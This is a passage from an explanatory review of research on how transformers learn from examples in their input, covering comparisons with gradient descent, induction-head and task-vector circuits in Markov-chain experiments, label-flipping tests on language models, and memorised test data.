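and the coefficients are $M_k X^\top y$. Methods like this are called second-order because they use the curvature of the error, meaning how quickly its slope changes, as well as the slope itself.

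For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is 5. Suppose both methods start from a slope of 1, which corresponds to $M_0 = 0.1$, and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.1.

| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Each gradient step halves the remaining error, while each Newton iteration squares the error as a fraction of the true slope, so 1/2 becomes 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. Both methods pass through 1.5 and 1.875 on their way to the true slope of 2, but Newton's method needs fewer updates.

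Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and that some individual layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformer also worked well on data whose inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Such data greatly slows gradient descent but barely affects Newton's method.

This is strong evidence that deep transformers don't take one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence that the network runs Newton's method itself. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can compute one iteration per layer, with a few extra layers for preparation. Their trained network did about three per layer, so it can't be using that exact construction. The comparison also relies on predictions, although now from every layer.

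The two accounts are similar, since both describe a network that refines its predictions from layer to layer and corrects for curvature. Von Oswald's deeper networks had also beaten plain gradient descent, and GD++ corrects for curvature. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Iterative Newton by approximating the inverse indirectly. They credit this result to *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov et al., 2024), which offers it as a plausible explanation of the Newton-like behaviour. Whether to call such a procedure improved gradient descent or a second-order method is largely a matter of naming.

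### Training on a limited set of functions

In all these experiments, the training program drew new functions at every step. With a limited set of functions, a different strategy would work best in training. If training used only 1,000 functions with exact answers, one example would be enough to identify the function, because two of them almost never give the same answer to a random input. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this training set, the counterpart of the two-coin predictor, would make no errors after one example but would fail on any function outside the set.

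Garg and colleagues trained networks on such limited sets. A network trained on 1,000 functions could learn new functions to some extent, and one trained on 10,000 did nearly as well as one trained on 32 million. Choosing the closest of the 10,000 functions would give an error of about 0.5, higher than the network's, so the network can't have been choosing from a stored list. It had learned a general method, even though a list would, in principle, have scored better on the training functions.

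Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) examined this change in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, using noisy answers. Below a threshold number of training functions, their transformers behaved like the ideal predictor for exactly those functions. Above it, they behaved like ridge regression, which is ideal when every function is possible. "Non-Bayesian" in the title refers to this departure from the best predictor for the actual training set. As in the digit experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, learning on held-out tasks depended on the variety of training tasks.

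The network can learn new functions, but it isn't equivalent to least squares. Least squares still recovers an exact linear function perfectly when all the inputs or all the coefficients are multiplied by the same number. The table gives the errors of Garg's network after 40 examples.

| Multiplied by | Inputs changed | Coefficients changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
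| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.0278 |

The network handled larger or smaller coefficients fairly well, but tripling the input values made its error nearly a thousand times as large. When the test inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, it matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. Fu's networks handled such inputs after training on them. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) similarly found in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* that transformers tolerated mild changes in the data, but severe ones weakened their ability to learn from examples.

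The claim that the network runs least squares is therefore accurate only for inputs similar to those in training. On other inputs, the network runs a procedure that no textbook formula describes.

### The step to language models

Every network so far in this section trained only on sequences of examples. Language models train on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples emerges without specific training for it. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers have blurred this difference. The claim that some setting of a transformer's weights carries out gradient descent is much weaker than the claim that a real language model's weights do.

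Shen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the stronger statement. In a model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, von Oswald's construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. Language models are also sensitive to the order of their examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues confirmed this difference by giving LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. They also found that learning from examples in the input behaved differently from fine-tuning, in which gradient descent changes the model's weights, across datasets and numbers of examples.

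The argument from zeros is the weakest of these, because many different weight matrices compute the same function. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction. The argument from order counts against an exact equivalence with gradient descent on the whole set, but it doesn't rule out methods that process one example at a time. Reading from left to right also isn't enough to explain why order matters, though Shen and colleagues suggest it is. Garg's transformer reads in the same direction and still comes close to least squares, which ignores order.

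The general objection still holds despite these doubts. A network trained only on linear functions can be expected to become good at linear regression, and its success is no evidence about a model trained on text. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### Context as a change to the weights

In a transformer, attention usually feeds into an ordinary layer of neurons. Dherin and colleagues show that removing the examples from the input leaves the output exactly the same if that layer's weights are changed in a specific way. This result doesn't depend on the task or on how the network was trained.

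Let $W$ be the layer's weight matrix, $a$ the output of attention without the examples, and $a'$ its output with them. The change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $a$ gives $Wa'$, which is what the layer would have computed with the examples present. Suppose $W$ is the single row (1, 1), $a$ is (1, 0) and $a'$ is (1, 2). The layer's output is 1 without the examples and 3 with them. The formula gives $\Delta W$ = (2, 0), and applying the new weights (3, 1) to $a$ also gives 3. Of all changes with the same effect, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also has rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. For complete transformers, the result requires a similar change in each layer and an adjustment to the layer's constant terms. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer network, where the outputs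 agreed to about one part in a million.

These changes describe a different calculation that would have given the same output, and the network never makes them. They also depend on the new input, so a second input with the same examples requires a different change. When gradient descent learns a line, by contrast, the same coefficients apply to every new input.

Dherin and colleagues also show that adding examples one at a time produces changes that have the form of gradient descent. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they concede that this form is a matter of algebra, because any series of changes to a matrix can be written as gradient descent with a suitable error function for each step. They add that the result holds for any input and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network.

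So the equivalence can't by itself be evidence of a learning algorithm, because it should apply equally well to networks that learn nothing from their input. In Nanda's addition network, for example, the numbers 50 and 80 would count as the context and the equals sign as the new input, and the two numbers would "update" the weights of the next layer. Von Oswald's equivalence, by contrast, holds only for particular weights, so it was possible to check whether training had produced them, and it might not have.

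Some of the experiments by Dherin's team depend on what the network has learned. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the calculated weight changes with those produced by fine-tuning the same weights on the same examples with gradient descent. Both sets of changes pointed in similar directions and reduced the error at a similar rate. There is no reason to expect this from an untrained network. The calculated changes also became steadily smaller as examples accumulated, as one would expect of a learner converging on an answer. When the team replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the changes stayed erratic.

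They also tested whether one fixed change can replace the examples for every new input. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, they calculated the exact changes for up to 100 inputs and fitted a single change to all of them. As the number of inputs grew, the fitted change more closely reproduced the network's predictions on inputs not used for fitting. In this case, something that resembles stored knowledge of the function can approximate the effect of the examples.

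## Transformers that predict random sequences

The regression experiments did not settle which calculation a standard transformer runs. Researchers have had more success with random sequences. In networks of a single design, they have traced one circuit that identifies a stored task and another that learns a new task.

The sequences come from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves from state to state at random, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In a simple weather model, there might be an 80% chance of sun tomorrow if today is sunny and a 40% chance if today is rainy. The full table of these probabilities is the chain's transition matrix. In the long run, each state takes up a fixed share of the sequence, and in this example two-thirds of the days are sunny.

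Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, each with ten states and a random transition matrix drawn before training. Each training sequence is a new run of one of these chains, so the same chains recur throughout training, but the same sequence almost never does. The transformer has to predict each state from the ones before it. Each chain is a task, and a held-out task is a new chain drawn in the same way.

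Gibson and colleagues built on this work by training networks on sequences of 256 states from between 8 and 1,024 chains. Their networks have two layers, each with an attention block followed by a feedforward block of ordinary neurons, which processes each position separately.

### Four strategies

A network can use how often each state occurs in the sequence, or how often each state follows each other state. It can predict directly from these statistics, or use them to work out which of the K stored chains probably produced the sequence and predict from that chain's transition matrix. The table lists the four combinations, with Gibson's names in brackets.

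| | Reads the prediction off the sequence | Infers which stored chain produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state frequencies | Single-state counting (1-Gen) | Single-state identification (1-Mem) |
| Pair frequencies | Pair counting (2-Gen) | Pair identification (2-Mem) |

The two "memorising" strategies, marked Mem, are task identification in Kirsch's sense. The two counting strategies are task learning, although single-state counting learns only how common each state is.

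The sequence A B A C A B A contains four As, two Bs and one C, so single-state counting makes A the most likely next state, with probability 4/7. Pair counting uses only the states that followed the earlier As, which were B, C and B, so it predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

The identification strategies also need a set of stored chains. Suppose there are two. In the first, A leads to B 50% of the time, to C 30% and back to A 20%, while B and C each lead to A 80% of the time. In the second, A leads back to A 80% of the time and to B and C 10% each, while B and C each lead to A 40% of the time. In both chains, B and C are equally likely to lead to B or C the rest of the time. The six transitions in the sequence are 600 times as likely under the first chain, so pair identification uses that chain almost exclusively. The single-state frequencies favour the first chain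 by a factor of only 1.2, so single-state identification averages the two.

| Prediction for the next state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state counting | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Pair counting | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Single-state identification | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Pair identification | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Like the counting predictor for coins, Gibson's counting predictors add one imaginary occurrence of each possible next state. With ten states, this would lower pair counting's estimate for B from 2/3 to 3/13, since three observations are little evidence about ten possibilities.

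Pair counting is the best strategy for new chains. Counting longer patterns wouldn't help, because the next state depends only on the current one. Pair identification is the best strategy for the training chains. With 128 stored chains, it nears its best performance after about 100 states, while pair counting needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

### Finding out which strategy a network uses

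Park and colleagues used two tests to separate the strategies. They shuffled the sequence to find out whether a network used pairs, since shuffling preserves how often each state appears but destroys the information about which state follows which. To find out whether the network used stored chains, they gave it a sequence from a new chain, inferred a transition matrix from its predictions, and checked whether this matrix was closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains. If the network relies only on the sequence, the matrix should be no closer to one set than to the other.

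They also modelled each network as a weighted mixture of the four strategies, and the mixtures reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. They fitted the weights using only sequences from the training chains, yet the same weights predicted how each network would perform on new chains. This is good evidence that the four strategies describe the networks' behaviour well, even when a network is between two strategies.

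Gibson and colleagues compared their networks with the four ideal predictors throughout training. Every network soon reached single-state counting. Networks trained on few chains then moved to single-state identification and gradually to pair identification. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to pair counting. Those trained on an intermediate number moved to pair counting and later to pair identification.

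The attention blocks changed along with the predictions. Gibson and colleagues found that the first attention block's focus on the immediately preceding state rose sharply when a network began to use pairs. The second block's focus on positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state rose only for pair counting. In pair identification, the second block spread its attention over most of the sequence.

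The researchers also intervened on the connections between blocks, using a method called edge ablation. They divided the network into 23 connections and recorded the signal along each one for 512 sequences. They then replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over those sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered most formed a candidate circuit for each strategy, which the researchers tested by ablating everything outside it at once.

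After a few adjustments, the circuits reproduced much of the full networks' behaviour. Removing any connection made the match worse, and adding one improved it only slightly. However, the circuit for pair identification came from a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the researchers needed many more connections to recover the performance, so the simple diagram is incomplete there.

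### The induction head

The circuit for pair counting is an induction head, a mechanism that researchers first identified in large language models. It uses the two attention blocks in sequence.

In the first layer, attention copies the preceding state into each position. In A B A C A B A, this gives the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
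| Preceding state | – | A | B | A | C | A | B |

In the second layer, attention compares the current state, A, with these copies. It finds matches at positions 2, 4 and 6 and reads the states there, which are B, C and B. Averaging them gives 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. The last feedforward block turns these frequencies into the network's output scores.

These steps are the same whichever chain produced the sequence. The weights contain only the procedure for copying, matching and averaging, and the network gets its information about the chain from the sequence. In the traced network, much of this information also passes through the first feedforward block. An induction head doesn't strictly need that block, and Gibson and colleagues suggest it may clean up the signal.

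The abrupt appearance of the induction head is puzzling at first because neither half seems useful alone. Copying the preceding state doesn't help if nothing later matches it, and there is nothing to match until the copies exist. Gibson and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer controlled almost entirely by the strength of the copying and the strength of the matching, each represented by a single number.

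They found two faint regularities in the data that push both numbers in the right direction. First, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state before the current one, so attending to the preceding state helps a little. Second, states that often follow the current state tend to have slightly more occurrences of it before them, so matching helps a little even while the first layer is still averaging over the whole sequence. Both numbers grow slowly until they are large enough to reinforce each other, and then the loss drops suddenly.

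To test this account, the researchers removed the first regularity by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence. The matching strength still grew in proportion to training time, but the copying strength now grew with the square of training time, as the theory predicted. The theory's prediction of how the time to form an induction head depends on sequence length held in the simplified model and in a larger transformer that encodes positions in a similar way, but it failed with rotary encoding, which the main networks used. The theory therefore explains why the head forms suddenly better than it predicts when the head will form in a standard transformer.

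### The task-vector circuit

Pair identification starts in the same way, with the first attention block fetching the preceding state. The first feedforward block then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers, and the second attention block averages these lists over the sequence. Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector, because it represents the chain that produced the sequence. The second feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state to produce the prediction:

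$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the encoding of a pair, $\varphi_n$ is the task vector, $s_n$ is the current state, and $\psi$ is the decoder, which retrieves the matching probabilities.

For the sequence A B A C A B A, the circuit encodes the pairs AB, BA, AC, CA, AB and BA and averages the six encodings. If the average matches the first stored chain from the earlier example, the decoder combines it with the current state A and returns 0.5 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for A.

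The encoding has to treat each pair as a unit. If it added a list for the first state to a list for the second, the encodings of AB and BA would have the same average as those of AA and BB, since both sets have one A and one B in each position. The feedforward block prevents this by giving each combination its own encoding.

The strongest evidence for the task vector comes from patching, in which researchers transfer activations from one run of a network into another. Gibson and colleagues recorded the task vectors while the network processed a sequence from one chain, then inserted them while it processed a sequence from a second chain. The network still used the current state of the second sequence, but predicted what would follow that state in the first chain. The decoder therefore gets its information about the chain from the task vector.

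Patching doesn't show whether the vector holds the pair frequencies or how likely each stored chain is. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover each of these from the task vectors, and from comparison vectors optimised to hold one or the other. When the number of chains was small enough for the size of the vector, the chain's identity was easier to recover from the task vectors than from vectors optimised to hold pair frequencies. The task vectors didn't seem optimised to hold the frequencies at any size.

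The weights must store the transition matrices themselves. Park and colleagues could reconstruct matrices of the training chains from neurons in the feedforward blocks when a network used pair identification, but not when it used pair counting.

### Competition in training

In Gibson's networks, the induction head formed during training only if there were more than about 94 chains. Near this threshold, whether it formed depended on chance. Among 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different random seeds, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps. Kirsch's runs on relabelled digits split similarly near their boundary.

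Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to a race between the two circuits, an idea that also appears in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024). In a simple model of the race, the network averages the predictions of two circuits, giving more weight to the one that predicts better. That circuit also gets more of the corrections from training, so it improves faster while the other stalls. A circuit with a small early lead can therefore win, even if the other would have been better in the end. With more chains, identification takes longer to learn, but the induction head takes about the same time to form, so the induction head wins when there are enough chains.

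Two interventions support this explanation. The first slowed the training of the first layer's attention to the preceding state by a factor of ten, and the threshold roughly doubled. The second sped up identification by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. A race would produce both results. The first result is particularly convincing because the intervention changed only how fast the network learned, not what it could compute.

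### Learning that appears and then fades

A network that relies on an induction head early in training can later lose its ability to learn new chains. In one of Park's experiments with 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped after about 600 training steps and then began to rise again, although the error on the training chains did not rise.

In the addition network, a general procedure replaced stored answers. The reverse happens here because pair identification predicts the training chains better than pair counting does. Training continues to reinforce any change that improves predictions on those chains, even if it worsens predictions on new ones.

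More chains delay the change. Gibson and colleagues measured the time between the appearance of pair counting and the point where a network's loss on the training chains fell below that of the ideal pair-counting predictor, which is impossible without storing information about the chains. This time grew approximately as

$$\Delta\tau_K \propto \frac{1}{(K_2^* - K)^2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7000$$

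so halving the distance to 7,000 chains makes the period about four times as long. If the formula is right, a network trained on more than 7,000 chains would go on using pair counting however long training lasted.

The figure of 7,000 comes from fitting a curve, because no finite experiment can show that a network will never change. A second extrapolation, based on different measurements, gives a similar value. Above about 256 chains, the networks stored only some of them, and the proportion stored fell as the number of chains grew. Extended in a straight line, this trend reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

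Gibson and colleagues suggest that this second threshold reflects limited storage. To test this, they built a small model with only the essential parts of the task-vector circuit and varied their sizes. Making the pair encoder deeper had almost no effect on the number of chains at which identification lost its advantage. Removing one decoder layer reduced that number by a factor of ten, and shortening the task vector also reduced it sharply. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving the right probabilities once the network has identified the chain.

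Park's results also fit an explanation based on storage. When the network's internal lists were four times as long, pair counting needed 1,024 chains to appear, sixteen times as many as before. With only two states per chain, the matrices were so easy to store that pair counting almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. In Kirsch's image experiments, by contrast, larger transformers were better at learning new tasks. The results may be compatible, because a network needs a certain size to run a learning procedure, but extra capacity also makes it easier to store the training tasks.

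### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the same changes without referring to circuits. In their account, a network behaves as if it were weighing two considerations: how well each strategy fits the training data, and how complex the strategy is. They describe its predictions as a weighted average of a generalising predictor, which corresponds to counting, and a memorising predictor, which corresponds to identification. The weights follow from

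$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in fit, and $\Delta C$ is its additional complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly evidence accumulates. A third constant adjusts how heavily complexity counts.

Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network favours the simpler generalising predictor. As training continues, the memorising predictor's better fit counts for more and can eventually outweigh its extra complexity. Adding training tasks delays this change, because the memorising predictor has to contain all of them and so becomes more complex. The delay grows more than proportionally with the extra complexity $\Delta C$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling $\Delta C$ would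 make the change take four times as long.

To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data of each predictor and measured the size of the compressed file. They then fitted the three constants to some of their networks and predicted the behaviour of others. The predictions were very accurate for urns, linear regression and a classification task, with a typical $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression. As the formula implies, the time until the networks stopped generalising increased faster than the number of tasks.

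They also found that networks with wider feedforward blocks were more likely to memorise. The formula represents this as a smaller penalty for complexity, while Gibson and colleagues would attribute it to extra storage. These accounts could describe the same fact at different levels, since a strategy that requires a long description also takes up a lot of space in the weights.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile at the lower threshold. Slowing down one part of training doesn't change how well either strategy fits the data or how far its code can be compressed, yet in Gibson's experiment it changed which strategy the network adopted. Wurgaft's formula could fit this result only if its constants changed, and it doesn't explain why they would change that way. Its strength is that it needs very little information about the network to predict when one strategy will replace another. Gibson's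 interventions are better evidence of what causes the replacement, at least in this task.

The accounts could also differ on whether a network can keep a general strategy forever. In Gibson and colleagues' account, beyond some limit the network cannot store enough to gain from memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no fixed limit, so the network eventually memorises if memorising fits even slightly better, although this could take practically forever as that advantage shrinks. Even their networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. They haven't tested the formula on Markov chains, where there are four strategies to compare, but they expect the extension to be straightforward.

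### One circuit, different strategies

It would be convenient if an induction head always meant learning and a task vector always meant identification. Neither is true.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer transformers that label handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two characters with their labels, followed by a third character of the same type as one of them. A character's label stays the same throughout training, so the network can either copy the label from the sequence or use the one stored in its weights. To find out which it does, the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label, so it was learning from the sequence. Later it gave the label from training.

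Under the later strategy, the network could use its stored knowledge only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the sequence, even if that label was beside the wrong character. Without the correct label, the network did barely better than chance, so it was using stored associations to choose between the labels in the sequence.

The induction heads in the second layer remained in place through this change. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer's final weights into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost the same, except at the very start of training. The change came from the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the preceding position and began attending to the current one. The network therefore used the same second-layer heads for learning and, later in training, for drawing on stored knowledge.

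The shared heads also help explain why learning from the sequence appeared at all, even though training later replaced it. In this set-up, it couldn't develop quickly by itself and relied on parts that were forming for the later strategy. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They also found that the network continued to learn from the sequence when the third character was an identical image to one of the first two, instead of another example of the same character, because this removed the later strategy's advantage.

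The task-vector circuit can serve both purposes too. Gibson and colleagues trained their small model of this circuit, which had no induction head, on a very large number of chains, and it came close to ideal pair counting on new chains. This required a sufficiently capable decoder and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, enough for all the transition probabilities of a ten-state chain. The decoder could then read the frequencies from the vector instead of retrieving a stored matrix. With few training chains, the same model used its task vector to identify them, even when the vector had room for the frequencies.

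The researchers also tested a full transformer, but kept it from forming an induction head by making the second attention block weight all positions equally. Once the network's internal lists had about 100 numbers, all four strategies appeared again as the number of chains and the length of training varied.

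## Language models given examples in a prompt

A large language model trains on an enormous collection of text by predicting each next word or word fragment from what comes before. Once the model is trained, a user can give it an input, called the prompt, that contains a few worked examples of a task followed by a new case. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and end with an unlabeled review. The model usually supplies a sensible label, even though its weights don't change.

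The examples might teach the model to distinguish good reviews from bad ones, or they might only indicate which familiar task the user wants, since the training text is full of reviews. In the Markov-chain experiments, researchers could distinguish learning a task from identifying a familiar one because they had chosen every chain in the training data. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in a language model's training text, so researchers alter the examples and observe how the answers change.

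### Random, flipped and arbitrary labels

Early evidence favoured identification. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and accuracy barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of text in the examples and the format mattered more than whether each label was right. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that how well a model withstands wrong labels depends on factors including the prompt template and the model's size.

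Random labels follow no rule that a model could learn. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) instead used consistently wrong labels, swapping the two labels in every example so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". It still marked the model's answers against the original labels, so a model that ignores the labels in the prompt keeps its normal accuracy, while one that follows them falls below 50%.

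With 16 examples of each class in the prompt, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the examples' labels were flipped. Reversing every answer would have given an accuracy of 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped labels most of the time. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. Smaller models hardly changed their answers, and no model in the original GPT-3 family fell significantly below chance.

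The same researchers also replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. The labels' meanings then gave no clue, so the model had to learn from the examples which word went with which kind of review. Small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 billion or 62 billion weights, but well above it with 540 billion.

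Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, seems to have made the PaLM models better at learning a labelling from examples but less likely to abandon the usual one. The tuned version of the smallest model did 9.6% better with arbitrary labels than the untuned version, but none of the tuned models fell below chance on flipped labels.

### What the label tests can rule out

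Each way of changing the labels rules out a different explanation.

| Labels in the prompt | Result | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy barely falls | The model needs correct labels | It could still learn from labels that follow a rule |
| Flipped | Large models fall below 50% | The model ignores the labels | It could do the familiar task and reverse the answer |
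| Arbitrary words | Large models stay accurate | The model relies on the labels' meaning | It could attach new names to familiar categories |

A single learner could produce the results for both random and flipped labels, though they may look contradictory. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the usual labelling applies rather than the flipped one, and assigns a 90% chance that each label in the prompt fits whichever labelling applies. Each label that fits the usual labelling multiplies the odds by nine, and each that fits the flipped one divides them by nine. If eight random labels split evenly, the odds remain at 99 to 1 and the model answers as usual. If all the labels are flipped, the first two reduce the odds to about 1.2 to 1, so the model still answers as usual. The third changes the answer by moving the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour of the flipped labelling, and after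 eight they are about 435,000 to 1.

This hypothetical learner responds to evidence, but random labels have almost no effect on it. A small model that ignores flipped labels could either have a stronger initial preference for the usual labelling or give each example less weight, and its answers alone don't show which.

The flipped-label test only requires a model to choose between two labellings of categories it already has, much as the two-coin predictor chooses between two coins. Arbitrary labels require a similar choice, because a model that can already recognise a favourable review only has to learn whether such reviews are labelled "foo" or "bar". The label tests therefore show that large models can learn a new link between categories and labels, but not that they can learn the categories themselves. Wei and colleagues also report that sufficiently large models could separate points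 by a linear rule under arbitrary labels, which is better evidence for learning because the meaning of a text can't supply the rule.

### Identification and learning scale differently

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured the two abilities separately in the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. They call task identification "task recognition", and a model can do it even when the labels in its examples are wrong. Task learning means picking up a relation between inputs and labels that was absent from training. Recognition alone gave nontrivial accuracy, but it didn't improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples.

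Identification should level off in this way, because once a model has identified which familiar task it was given, further examples don't help. Similarly, more tosses can't move the two-coin predictor's estimate beyond the closer of its two biases. Improvement that continues over many examples is therefore better evidence of learning than a jump after the first few.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that, under mild assumptions, a model can efficiently learn tasks from a prompt if its training data is a mixture of hidden tasks. The proof holds even when the prompt looks very different from the training text, as a string of unrelated examples does. In their analysis, the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach it.

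The result depends on which tasks are in the mixture that generated the training text. If the task in the prompt is one of them, a model that has learned the mixture only has to identify the task. The theorem explains how a few examples can be enough for such tasks, but it doesn't establish that every task people put in a prompt belongs to the mixture.

The two abilities also compete during training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both abilities as language models trained and found that stronger competition was correlated with worse performance when the models were given examples. When they combined models adaptively, based on the two abilities, two small models together outperformed one with more than twice as many weights. The competition resembles the race between circuits that Gibson and colleagues found in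 small networks, although a correlation in large models is much weaker evidence than an intervention that slows one circuit down.

### Memorised test data

Another difficulty is that a language model may have read public datasets in training. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 for this on four datasets in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*. They gave the model the first part of each item and asked it to produce the rest. Many endings would make sense, so an exact or nearly exact match suggests the model had memorised the item. They then added up to 200 other items from the same dataset to the prompt as examples.

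Without examples, GPT-4 reproduced between 11% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 examples it reproduced between 18% and 63.5%, and with 100 or 200 between 24% and 75%. Leaving out the labels usually made little difference. The examples seem to have helped the model recognise the dataset itself and recall memorised text, which is a very literal form of identification.

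Golchin and colleagues then compared this recall with GPT-4's accuracy on the ordinary version of each task. On the three datasets where recall reached about 40% or more, examples improved accuracy, and accuracy and recall rose together, with correlations between 0.88 and 1.00. On the fourth dataset, RTE, recall never exceeded 24% and the correlation was −0.30.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each compares results for only five prompt sizes, and any two measures that rise with the number of examples will correlate. A more informative result is that GPT-4 was nearly always more accurate on the items it could reproduce than on the others. This doesn't prove that it used the stored text to classify them, because items that are easy to memorise may also be easy to classify. The study does show that an improvement on a public dataset can't by itself be evidence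 of learning.

### Copying and classifying random tokens

Researchers can build tasks from random material so that a model cannot rely on memorized answers. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, used random tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads). They tested ten Pythia models and several models from Meta's LLaMA family. The Pythia models have between 14 million and 12 billion weights and come with saved copies from throughout training.

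Four of their tasks used only random tokens. In the simplest, the model sees a sequence of tokens, followed by a target token and some filler. The sequence then appears again, and the model has to produce the target. The second task adds different filler inside each copy of the sequence. In the third, the model has to produce the token at a fixed position in a short list, and has to work out the position from the examples. In the fourth, a label depends on which of two tokens appears among distractors.

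The last two tasks used knowledge from training. In one, the model had to translate common words after a few examples. In the other, it had to name a country's capital after two countries swapped capitals. If Canada and Germany swap and Canada's capital becomes Berlin, the answer for Germany is Ottawa, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

The next table gives accuracy on some of the random-token tasks for the largest Pythia model and for LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

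| Task | Pythia, 12 billion | LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sequence of 10 tokens | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| The same, with 10 tokens of filler inside each copy | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Copy the first of four tokens | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Copy the second of four tokens | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Copy the last of four tokens | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Label by token, no distractors | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Label by token, 10 distractors | 66.9% | 71.8% |

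The training text almost certainly contains none of these sequences, so the models can't be recalling answers. Simple copying needs an induction head or something like it, and every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights did it almost perfectly. Pythia did much worse at finding the second token, scoring about the same as a random choice among the four tokens, even though the rule is simple and every example followed it.

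### Does the procedure depend on the tokens?

A procedure that only matches and copies should work for any tokens. To test this, Niu and colleagues compared how well models copied common and rare tokens. They estimated how common a token was from its position in the model's vocabulary list, since the method that builds the list adds frequent combinations first. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy had a correlation of −0.76 with list position, so copying got worse as tokens got rarer. Every model they compared also did better with common whole words than with tokens drawn from the whole list.

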